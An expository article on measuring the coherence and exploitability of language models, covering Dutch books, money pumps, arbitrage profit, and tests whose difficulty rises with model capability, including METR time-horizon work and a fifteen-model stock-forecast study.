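# Measuring AI coherence and exploitability as tasks get harder

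## What coherence and exploitability mean, and why fixed tests mislead

In decision theory, coherence means that a system's probabilities or choices are consistent with one another, as judged by stated axioms. Exploitability is how much an opponent from a stated class can gain from the way the system bets, trades or plays. The two are related because an incoherent system will often find each deal in a series acceptable even though the whole series loses it money with nothing in return. Philosophers and economists developed both ideas with people in mind. Researchers now apply them to language models because people use these models to make forecasts, rank alternatives and take actions.

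Coherence tests have a large practical advantage because the tester needs only the model's own answers, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*. The tester doesn't have to write an answer key or wait to see how events turn out.

### Probabilities as prices

Suppose someone asks a model for the probability of rain tomorrow and it answers 0.6. In a separate conversation, someone asks for the probability of no rain and it answers 0.5. Either answer could be reasonable on its own, but a model that trades on both will lose money. It would pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it rains, and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the model spends 1.10, gets 1.00 back, and loses 0.10 whether or not it rains. If its answers had been 0.4 and 0.5, an opponent could have bought both tickets from it for 0.90 and collected 1.00.

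A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. Each bet is fair by the system's own probabilities, but together they lose it money whatever happens. A bet is fair if its expected gain is zero. By the model's probabilities, the rain ticket has a 0.6 chance of gaining 0.40 and a 0.4 chance of losing 0.60, so its expected gain is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0.

The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, and de Finetti used the word "coherent" for probabilities that don't allow a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the two theorems behind it. If a set of prices breaks the axioms of probability (no probability is below zero, something certain has probability 1, and the probability that one of several incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities), some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a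 loss. If the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of ordinary bets does.

Incoherence also varies in degree. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures it by the arbitrage profit, which is the largest guaranteed gain per unit staked. A linear program can find this for any list of events whose logical relations are known. In the rain case, the two tickets make a total stake of 2.00, so a gain of 0.10 is an arbitrage profit of 0.05. The arbitrage profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. Lowering each answer by 0.05 gives the coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45, and no coherent pair is closer.

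A model that answers a question about the weather has not placed a bet. The sure loss in the theorem occurs only if somebody places and settles the bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an incoherent agent can decline to bet, or meet a bookmaker who takes the wrong side by mistake. Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded the loss as a symptom of inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar similarly treat the profits from a language model's incoherence as a measure of that incoherence, not as money anyone could earn. In their sense, coherence is a property of the model's responses, whether or not those responses reflect anything worth calling a belief.

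The claim that a particular 300-digit number is prime is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so the strict standard allows only a price of 1 or 0. If a model answers 0.3, anyone who has done the calculation can take money from it. Yet 0.3 may be a sensible answer for a system that has not done the calculation. Full coherence would require knowing every logical consequence of everything, so how hard it is to be coherent depends on how hard the questions are.

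### Preferences, utility and the money pump

A preference ranks one option above another. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry without the umbrella has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the walker stays dry whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

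In most modern usage, these numbers only encode preferences and need not represent money or pleasure. The sizes of the gaps between them matter as well as their order. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8, the ranking would stay the same, but leaving the umbrella at home would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

When does a set of preferences admit such numbers at all? Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, lists four axioms that together suffice when each option has finitely many possible outcomes:

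- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a preference between two options survives when the same third option is mixed into both with the same probability.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed.

A system with coherent probabilities whose choices maximize the expected value of one utility function meets the standard of *ideal agency*.

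Now suppose a model breaks transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it holds A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a fee of 1. The model prefers C, so it pays. The trader then offers B for C, and then A for B, each for another fee of 1, and the model accepts both trades. It now holds A again but is 3 poorer. This is called a money pump, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Gustafsson retells the original version, from 1955, in which a dean charges a newly hired professor $20 for each of three swaps among job contracts. The professor ends up with the first contract again, $60 poorer.

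A person can have circular preferences without being stupid. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three, and in that case prefers the sweeter cup. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

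An agent who sees all three offers coming can escape the simple pump by refusing the first. Gustafsson accepts this and builds other sequences of offers that exploit agents who look ahead. He also requires that the exploiter know nothing the victim does not, since losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. An exploitability figure is therefore meaningless unless the reader knows who the opponent is and what each side knows. A forecaster with perfectly coherent probabilities but poor information will still lose steadily to a well-informed bettor, although no set of bets guarantees the loss in advance.

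### Coherence, accuracy, stability and good values

Coherence is easy to confuse with three other things that people want from an AI system, and test scores often blur them together.

Coherence is most easily confused with accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. These forecasts are worthless, but they are coherent, so no one can make a Dutch book against the forecaster. An incoherent model can also be more accurate than a coherent one. Suppose it rains on 55 percent of days like tomorrow. The model that answered 0.6 and 0.5 is incoherent but off by only 0.05 on each question, while a coherent model that answers 0.95 and 0.05 is off by 0.40 on each. In practice, more coherent models do tend to be more accurate. Across 15 models that forecast next-day stock returns, Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91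 between coherence and accuracy.

Then there is stability between repeated runs. A model that answers 0.6 and 0.5 every single time is perfectly stable, and loses the same 0.10 every single time. Another model might answer 0.6 and 0.4 in one run and 0.3 and 0.7 in the next; each run is coherent and the model is unstable. (An opponent who could deal with both runs would buy the rain ticket for 0.30 and sell it for 0.60, so the verdict depends on whether the tester treats the runs as one agent. Andrews advises fixing a role for the model within each batch of questions for a related reason, since it is not clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree.)

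Stability is separate from accuracy too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run an agent on the same task several times, take its success rate p, and score its consistency as (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Of two agents with 50 percent accuracy, one may solve the same half of the tasks on every attempt and score 1, while the other solves each task on half its attempts and scores 0. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose but overall reliability, which also counts tolerance of changed conditions and well-judged confidence, improved only slightly.

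Good values are the last of the three. Andrews writes that a model can satisfy every axiom of expected utility and have a prior and a utility function that "could be terrible." A system that consistently prefers defrauding more pensioners to defrauding fewer, and plans accordingly, satisfies the axioms. An assistant that sincerely aims to help flood victims violates them if its preferences among three relief charities run in a circle.

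### The convergence claim and the ceiling

The *convergence claim* is that AI systems approach ideal agency as they become more capable. Capability here means a model's general level of performance, measured separately from its coherence. The claim appears in the title of *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. *Utility Engineering* (2025) makes an empirical version of the claim, that language models increasingly show the hallmarks of expected utility maximizers as they grow in scale.

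Most existing coherence tests are fixed-difficulty tests, which give weak and strong models the same questions to see whether the strong ones do better. This approach has two problems.

The first problem with fixed tests is that scores reach a ceiling. If one model contradicts itself on one question in a thousand and another on one in ten thousand, both will usually get a perfect score on a test of a hundred questions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models, saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and the gaps between them are too small to tell from noise. The paper compares the best and fifth-best scores on each of 60 benchmarks and finds high or very high saturation in 29. Those benchmarks cover areas such as knowledge, reasoning and coding. Coherence tests may saturate at a different rate,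 but their scores have a ceiling too. The paper also stresses that saturation may mean either that the models have mastered the task or that the test can no longer show where they differ.

*SimGuide* (2026), a study of how AI agents plan around a user's preferences, shows how the same test can distinguish less between methods when the model is stronger. It makes five comparisons between ways of describing the user to the agent. With Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of three models, all five showed clear differences. With GPT-4o three did, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 only two, because most of the better methods already had perfect scores on most tasks. Someone who saw only the Claude results might conclude that the choice of method hardly matters.

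Equal scores can hide large differences between models as well as between methods. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a team from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions used only problems that models had solved correctly, so the scores could not distinguish the models. They had another language model compare the written solutions in pairs, then used its verdicts to predict how each model would do on harder problems. The prediction error was about five times smaller than that of a baseline that used only the scores. The method was less reliable for a new type of model, as judge models from late 2024 underestimated the first models trained to reason at length.

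The second problem is that the tasks change as models get stronger. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Hot Mess of AI* that people entrust more capable AI with more general and consequential tasks. A model that once gave single forecasts may next have to keep hundreds of linked forecasts consistent. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding events to a set can never reduce the arbitrage profit, because the opponent keeps every old bet and gains new ones. So a model could improve on every small set of questions and still be more exploitable on the larger set it is actually used for.

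The difficulty of a test's questions can change the direction of a trend. Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from consistent mistakes. This is a kind of instability, and measuring it does not test the axioms above. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as models in the Qwen3 family grew larger, so a test made only of those questions would have shown steady progress. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy.

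Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) come closest to stating the worry in general terms in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question had 24 versions, with changes such as rewording, different worked examples or stray characters, and a model counted as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy on a dataset explained 92.4 percent of the variance in consistency. On film-review sentiment, where every model was 95 to 97 percent accurate, consistency ranged from 81 to 94 percent. They conclude that consistency mostly comes with mastery of a particular task and is only weakly a trait of the model.

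Part of that link is automatic, since a model that is right in all 24 versions must also agree with itself. The team compared its results with a chance baseline, which reached only 33 to 54 percent on the film reviews, but the baseline treats every question in a dataset as equally hard. A model that always gets the easy questions right and makes mistakes only on a few hard ones would beat it without any separate tendency to be consistent. On one reading-comprehension dataset, however, something besides mastery of the task seems to have affected consistency. Two models from the same family differed by a single point in accuracy, yet the larger was consistent on 78 percent of questions and the smaller on 56 percent.

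Separating the two explanations requires a capability-matched test, whose problems get harder as the models get more capable, so that each model is tested at the limit of what it can do. If models grow more coherent only on problems that have become easy for them, coherence should rise with capability on fixed-difficulty tests but stay flat or fall on capability-matched ones. The convergence claim requires coherence to rise on both.

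## How to make a test harder as models improve

A capability-matched test needs a way to make its problems harder. Ideally, raising the difficulty would only make it harder to stay coherent. Testers can raise it in at least five ways, but each has other effects too.

### Five ways to raise difficulty

The most direct way is to add logically related questions. If a model is asked for the probabilities of rain and of no rain, its answers must satisfy one constraint, that they sum to 1. If it is asked about ten events and every pair of them happening together, it must give 55 probabilities that satisfy at least 90 constraints, because no pair can be more probable than either of its events alone. But a longer list also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, even if no single question is harder. For example, it is harder to get ten simple sums all right than to get one right. Zhou, Pacchiardi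 and colleagues (2025) call this amalgamation in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Longer lists also give an opponent more bets to combine, so arbitrage profits from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable.

A preference test gets harder when the options are closer in value. Almost any model would rather have $100 than $10. Choosing between a $1,500 flat with a 20-minute commute and a $1,350 flat with a 35-minute commute takes more thought, and a slight change in how the model weighs rent against time can flip the choice. But the model may be indifferent between close options. If it values three options equally and picks at random from each pair, its choices will form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) a quarter of the time. Such a circle also loses the model little money, because a trader can charge no more for a swap than the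 model thinks the swap is worth, which is close to nothing when the options are nearly equal. So as the options get closer in value, violations can become more common while the money an opponent could extract falls.

Longer tasks are harder in a different way, because the model has to keep track of what it has done and why over a growing text that includes its own mistakes. A drop in consistency over 500 steps could come from losing track of earlier actions or the reasons for them, from the length of the text, or from the mistakes in it.

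Adding distracting context, which is irrelevant material placed around the questions, tests whether a model's answers depend only on relevant information. The material has to be truly irrelevant. An article about drought placed before a question about tomorrow's rain might give the model a good reason to change its answer. Distractions also lengthen the text, so a fair comparison needs a version of the test with neutral padding of the same length instead.

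Testers can also make an exploitability test harder by using a stronger opponent. The system being tested hasn't changed, so it may lose more only because the new opponent searches better or has more information.

Any way of making a test harder can also change the form of its questions. Going from two answer options to five makes a lucky guess less likely without making the problem harder. Newly written questions may be harder partly because a model may have seen the older ones, or similar ones, in training. Zhou and colleagues rate questions for "unguessability" and "atypicality" to separate these features from the demands of the problem.

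### When difficulty follows capability

Let V be the share of answers that violate an axiom, c the capability of a model and d the difficulty of the test. V depends on both c and d. If difficulty follows capability by some rule D, so that d = D(c), the chain rule of calculus gives the change in violations from one model to a slightly more capable one:

dV/dc = ∂V/∂c + (∂V/∂d) · D′(c)

Here ∂V/∂c is the effect of more capability on questions of the same difficulty, which is negative if stronger models do better on the same test. ∂V/∂d is the effect of harder questions on the same model, which is normally positive. D′(c) is how fast difficulty rises with capability. On a fixed-difficulty test D′(c) is zero, so the trend shows only ∂V/∂c and can't be used to predict what will happen once the questions get harder.

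As an invented example, suppose violations follow V = 0.02 · d/√c, where d is difficulty and c is capability. Violations then double when difficulty doubles and halve when capability quadruples.

| How difficulty changes | V at c = 1 | V at c = 4 | V at c = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at d = 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Rises to 2, then 4 (d = √c) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Rises to 4, then 16 (d = c) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

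All three rows describe the same models. Violations fall by three quarters if difficulty stays at 1 and quadruple if difficulty rises in step with capability, so a researcher could accurately report either trend.

The choice of rule D can change the result, because a test designer who makes the questions harder fast enough can make any family of models look worse. At least two rules can be justified. One matches the test's difficulty to that of the tasks people actually give each model, which is what matters for how the model behaves in use. The other sets the difficulty so that each model gets about half the answers right, which tests every model at the limit of its ability. The two rules may give different trends.

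Once someone has chosen the questions for each model, the units used to measure capability and difficulty don't affect whether violations rise or fall from model to model. But a claim that difficulty rose "as fast as" capability means little unless both scales have meaningful units.

### The difficulty at which consistency falls to half

A tester can measure how difficult problems must become before a model is consistent only half the time, instead of scoring its consistency at one difficulty. This measure has no ceiling as long as someone can write harder problems.

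If a model is consistent on each step of a task with probability p, independently of the other steps, it is consistent on all n steps with probability pⁿ. This probability falls to one half at n = ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and about 693 for p = 0.999. A fixed ten-step test would obscure this tenfold difference, because the two models would score about 90 and 99 percent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula for accuracy in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, and argue that short tests can give a false impression of slowing progress.

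The halfway mark needs to be checked against chance. A model that chooses at random between each pair of three options is transitive 75 percent of the time, so even random choices stay above 50 percent on sets of three. The tester would have to use larger sets or put the mark halfway between chance and perfect transitivity.

The formula also assumes that steps are independent, and Sinha and colleagues showed that they often are not. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had the plan and all the knowledge it needed, so it could fail only in execution. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half of its runs without a mistake once the task reached 15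 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, which could not happen if p were constant.

To find out why, the team rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even with a history free of mistakes, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more mistakes the team planted in the history, the further accuracy fell. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 lost almost no accuracy over a long, correct history, but planted mistakes still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

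The experiment tested models from 2025 on arithmetic, so it doesn't show that preferences or probabilities decay in the same way. In a coherence test, a visible history might even help. A model that sees it gave rain a probability of 0.6 can work out that "no rain" should get 0.4. The tester has to decide whether to show models their earlier answers, and do the same at every difficulty level.

Models can also notice a mistake and repair it, which the formula rules out. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, models can finish longer tasks mainly because they have become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. That paper introduced the best-known threshold of this kind, the *50% time horizon*, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

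Time horizons show another way in which independence fails. If every hour of work carried the same independent risk of failure, a model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would be about 3.1 times its 80 percent horizon. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, in May 2026 METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, estimated these at about 12 hours and 1.5 hours for the best public models. Both estimates are rough, but they differ by a factor of about eight.

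One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a great deal. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. This split would matter a good deal in a coherence test, because an opponent could look for the problems where the model always fails.

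### Measuring difficulty without circularity

It is safer to judge a question's difficulty by something outside the behavior under test. If "hard" means that models contradict themselves on a question, then models are less coherent on hard questions by definition. Other signs taken from a model's own behavior have a milder form of the same problem. Hägele and colleagues, for instance, grouped questions by how long models reasoned about them, but a model that loses track of its reasoning may both reason for longer and give more varied answers, regardless of how hard the question is.

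Human completion time is one such outside measure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts 50 percent success. The horizon describes task difficulty, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

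METR also counts work as one long task only if nobody could easily split it into independent parts. By this rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. The same rule is useful for coherence tests, because a model has to reconcile its answers to a thousand linked questions, whereas a thousand unrelated ones only make the test bigger.

Time horizons have grown so fast that METR has had to make its test harder. The original paper estimated OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By March 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the wide interval to the model having nearly saturated the tasks. METR later warned that measurements above 16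 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A model's limit therefore depends on the kind of task as well as its length, so a capability-matched test of coherence would have to find that limit separately for forecasts, preferences and plans.

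Human times also contain errors. METR had no valid measurement for 29 percent of the 228 tasks in its earlier suite and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of such errors in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human times are therefore more reliable for measuring the trend than for measuring the exact difficulty a model can handle.

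Making a task take humans ten times as long doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They also cite work on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks, where human time predicted AI success poorly.

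A coherence test would need its own measurements of how long people take to give a *consistent* set of answers, because anyone can state a hundred inconsistent preferences in a few minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis rests on *item response theory*, a family of statistical methods from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that a model with ability a solves a problem of difficulty b is

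P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If a model's ability equals a problem's difficulty, the model solves the problem half the time. If its ability is 1 above the difficulty, it succeeds 73 percent of the time, and if it is 2 above, 88 percent. The method estimates both abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit a record of which models solved which problems.

These difficulty estimates are circular again because they come from the behavior of models, and they depend on which models and problems are in the pool. A problem that is hard for one generation of models because of a shared weakness may be easy for people and for the next generation. A tester can reduce the circularity by estimating difficulty from one group of models, using only whether their answers were correct, and then measuring coherence in another group. Nguyen and Fithian also tie the estimated difficulties to human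 time. They then check whether human time predicts difficulty, and whether a given step in human time corresponds to the same change in difficulty everywhere on the scale. They found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes through this check.

Zhou and colleagues rate what each question demands, which doesn't require timing people or testing a pool of models. They wrote 18 *demand scales*, each running from 0 to "5 or more," with sample questions for every level. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover atypicality and volume. For example, a well-known test of social understanding asks where Sally will look for her marble after she leaves it in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. This question might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

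A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, and the team compared its ratings with those of people. They also tested 15 language models on the questions. A model's results at each level of a demand show its ability on that scale, and comparing its abilities with a question's demands helps to explain failures. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

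The ratings also predicted success on individual questions. A predictor trained on them did better than predictors that worked directly from the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks not in its training data. Zhou and colleagues point out in the supplement to the version *Nature* published in 2026 that a model's profile depends only on its own results, so adding or removing other models doesn't change it. This is useful when the models under comparison change every few months.

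The scales rate questions one at a time, but the difficulty of being coherent often lies in how questions relate to each other. For example, it is easy to give a probability for "Will it rain on Saturday?" and for "Will the match on Saturday go ahead?", but harder to notice that the two answers constrain each other. A tester would need another scale for how many questions are linked and how hidden the links are. The top of the existing scales may also need finer levels, since "5 or more" puts every extremely demanding question into one group.

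### A grid of models and difficulty levels

Using an outside measure of difficulty, the tester makes a table with a row for each model, ordered by capability, and a column for each difficulty level, then measures violations in every cell. Each column shows the trend across models at a fixed difficulty, and each row shows how one model responds to harder questions. The capability-matched trend runs diagonally. People who disagree about the right rule D can each read the trend along their own path through the same table.

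The difficulty levels must range from questions the weakest model handles well to questions the strongest model can't handle. The tester should vary only one source of difficulty at a time. For example, if the links between questions become harder to spot, the number of questions, their length and the answer format should stay the same.

Every level needs items that no model has seen in training. Programs can generate some of these, as in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where a new dictionary creates a new problem. Questions about everyday preferences are harder to produce in bulk, and the tester would have to check that new ones are as hard as the old ones.

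Repeated runs show how stable a model's choices are, but they don't replace more questions. In METR's data, a model's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that this would have happened in about 60 percent of cases if the runs were independent. The sixtieth run on a question therefore adds little information. With 1,200 answers per cell, 200 questions with six runs each would be better than 20 questions with 60 runs each.

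The tester also has to calculate how a model that chooses at random would score at each level. Its choices would be transitive on 75 percent of sets of three options but only 12 percent of sets of five, so scores will drop steeply between the two even if the model chooses at random at both levels. A second baseline should follow a trivial rule, such as always preferring the option that comes first in the alphabet, because choices made this way are perfectly transitive but aren't evidence of what a model values.

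Results near chance or the maximum score provide little information about how difficulty affects a model. A weak model that already answers at random cannot get much worse as questions get harder, and a strong model may already get the maximum score on easy ones. A flat trend made up of such results would be an artifact of the test.

When the questions have correct answers, the tester should also record accuracy. The tester can then compare a weaker and a stronger model, each at the difficulty where it gets half the answers right. If the stronger model still contradicts itself less, mastery of the questions can't easily explain the difference, which makes it much better evidence of a separate tendency toward coherence.

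## Probability forecasts and guaranteed betting losses

Forecasts are a good place to start filling in this grid because a tester can choose events with obvious logical relations and easily add more.

### De Finetti's theorem and the arbitrage profit

Suppose a tester asks a model for the probabilities of n events, E₁ to Eₙ, and the model answers p₁ to pₙ. An *atom* is a possible combination of which events happen and which don't. There are m atoms, ω₁ to ωₘ, and exactly one of them comes true. For example, the events "it rains tomorrow" and "the match goes ahead tomorrow" produce four atoms, including "rain and a match" and "rain and no match".

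De Finetti's theorem, as Andrews states it, is that two conditions always hold or fail together:

- No Dutch book exists against p₁ to pₙ.
- Some probability distribution over the atoms gives each event Eᵢ the probability pᵢ.

Because the theorem holds in both directions, a search for the best Dutch book tests everything that coherence requires of a set of answers. A list of simpler checks can miss an incoherence. For example, if a model gives each of three candidates for one seat a probability of 0.5, a check on pairs would pass because any two add up to 1, but all three add up to 1.5, which exceeds the limit of 1.

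To set up the search, let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event Eᵢ happens in atom ωⱼ and 0 if it doesn't. The opponent puts a stake bᵢ on each event. A positive stake buys tickets and a negative stake sells them. A ticket costs pᵢ and pays 1 if the event happens, so in atom ωⱼ the opponent gains bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) on that event. The arbitrage profit is

ℓ(p) = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

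The sum is the opponent's total gain if ωⱼ comes true. The minimum over atoms is the opponent's worst-case gain, and the maximum over stakes is the largest such gain the opponent can guarantee. Without the limit on the total stake, the opponent could double the profit by doubling every bet.

Finding a Dutch book is a linear programming problem, which means maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. Computing time grows only polynomially with the number of events and atoms (the possible combinations of outcomes), but the number of atoms can grow quickly as events are added. Twenty unrelated events produce more than a million atoms, so a bettor with limited computing power may miss a Dutch book in a large set of events.

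Andrews and Sarkar give an example from their stock forecasts. Let z be a stock's return on the next day, divided by the standard deviation of its recent returns. In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 that z would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability the model gave for the wide range.

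The opponent buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If z lands between −1 and 1, the opponent collects a third on one of the narrow tickets and owes a third on the wide one. If z lands anywhere else, no ticket pays. Either way, the opponent keeps the difference of about 0.011.

### The distance to the nearest coherent forecast

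The arbitrage profit equals a distance, as in the rain example, because every linear program has a *dual*, a second problem with the same answer. Here the dual is

ℓ(p) = min over π of max over i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|

where π is a probability distribution over the atoms and (Mπ)ᵢ is the probability it gives to event Eᵢ. In words, the profit is the smallest change that makes the answers coherent, where the size of a change is that of the answer that moves most. In the stock example, the three answers have to close a gap of 0.0334 between them, so at least one must move by a third of it. Raising both narrow ranges by 0.011 and lowering the wide one by 0.011 does the job.

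The opponent's guaranteed gain per unit staked can't exceed the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent forecast. Suppose some coherent forecast differs from the model's answers by at most d on every event. Bets at that forecast's prices would have an expected gain of zero under its own probabilities. Moving each price by at most d changes this expected gain by at most d per unit staked. A guaranteed gain can't exceed an expected gain, so the opponent can't be sure of winning more than d per unit staked. The other half of the equality follows from the minimax theorem, which shows that some set of bets guarantees a gain equal to the full distance.

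The form of a question also affects its score. A gap of 0.0334 gives an arbitrage profit of 0.0167 when the question covers an event and its opposite, but only 0.0111 when it has three possible answers and 0.0067 when it has five. A model could therefore make larger mistakes on questions with more answers and still have a lower arbitrage profit on them.

### Fifteen models and fourteen events

Andrews and Sarkar tested language models on 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date between August and December 2025. The model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. The researchers divided the values of z into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges combine into 16 events, or 14 without the impossible and certain events. They asked about each event in a separate conversation, as if the questions came from different users.

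Arbitrage profit from the forecasts of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, averaged 0.0021, or about a fifth of a cent per dollar staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain this, since the model gave four decimal places and rounding at that precision produces a profit of at most 0.00005.

The 14 other models were all less coherent. Mistral Small 3.2 came last with an average profit of 0.1994, roughly a hundred times that of GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Of the 105 pairs of models, the data clearly separated 101 by coherence but only 32 by accuracy.

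The narrow spread in accuracy is not surprising, because even a very good forecaster of next-day stock returns can do little better than past frequencies. The two rankings still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Part of that agreement is mathematical. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) extends a known result that moving incoherent answers to the nearest coherent ones, measured by squared distance, improves their total Brier score whatever happens. In the earlier example, a model gave 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain. Its squared errors sum to 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it stays dry, while the coherent answers 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.405 and 0.605. Incoherence always worsens the score in this way, but usually only slightly. Correcting 14 answers with an arbitrage profit of 0.2 is guaranteed to improve their average Brier score by at least 0.003, compared with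 a total spread between models of 0.019.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model in the comparison, even though Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are newer and much stronger in general. This matters for the convergence claim because, at least at the top of the ranking, coherence on this test did not simply follow capability.

### Harder forecasts for one model

The 15 models fill one column of the grid. Andrews and Sarkar then filled one row by varying the difficulty for GPT-OSS-120B alone. Their difficulty experiments therefore show how harder questions affect this model, but not how that effect changes with capability. They chose GPT-OSS-120B partly because it looked unusually coherent in early trials, so it may not be typical.

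They began by showing the model two stocks at once. Even on questions about only one of the stocks, its answers were less coherent than in the original test, which suggests the extra material in the prompt did some harm. They then added 16 joint events, such as both stocks falling by more than one standard deviation on the same day. This raised the average profit by 0.0024, which is more than the model's average profit in the original test.

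Forecasts over several days gave a similar result. A four-day forecast has 256 atoms. At every horizon, the profit rose when the set included events that linked the days. Comparing horizons is harder because the prompt specified the number of days. The model's next-day forecasts were more coherent when the prompt mentioned three days than when it mentioned two.

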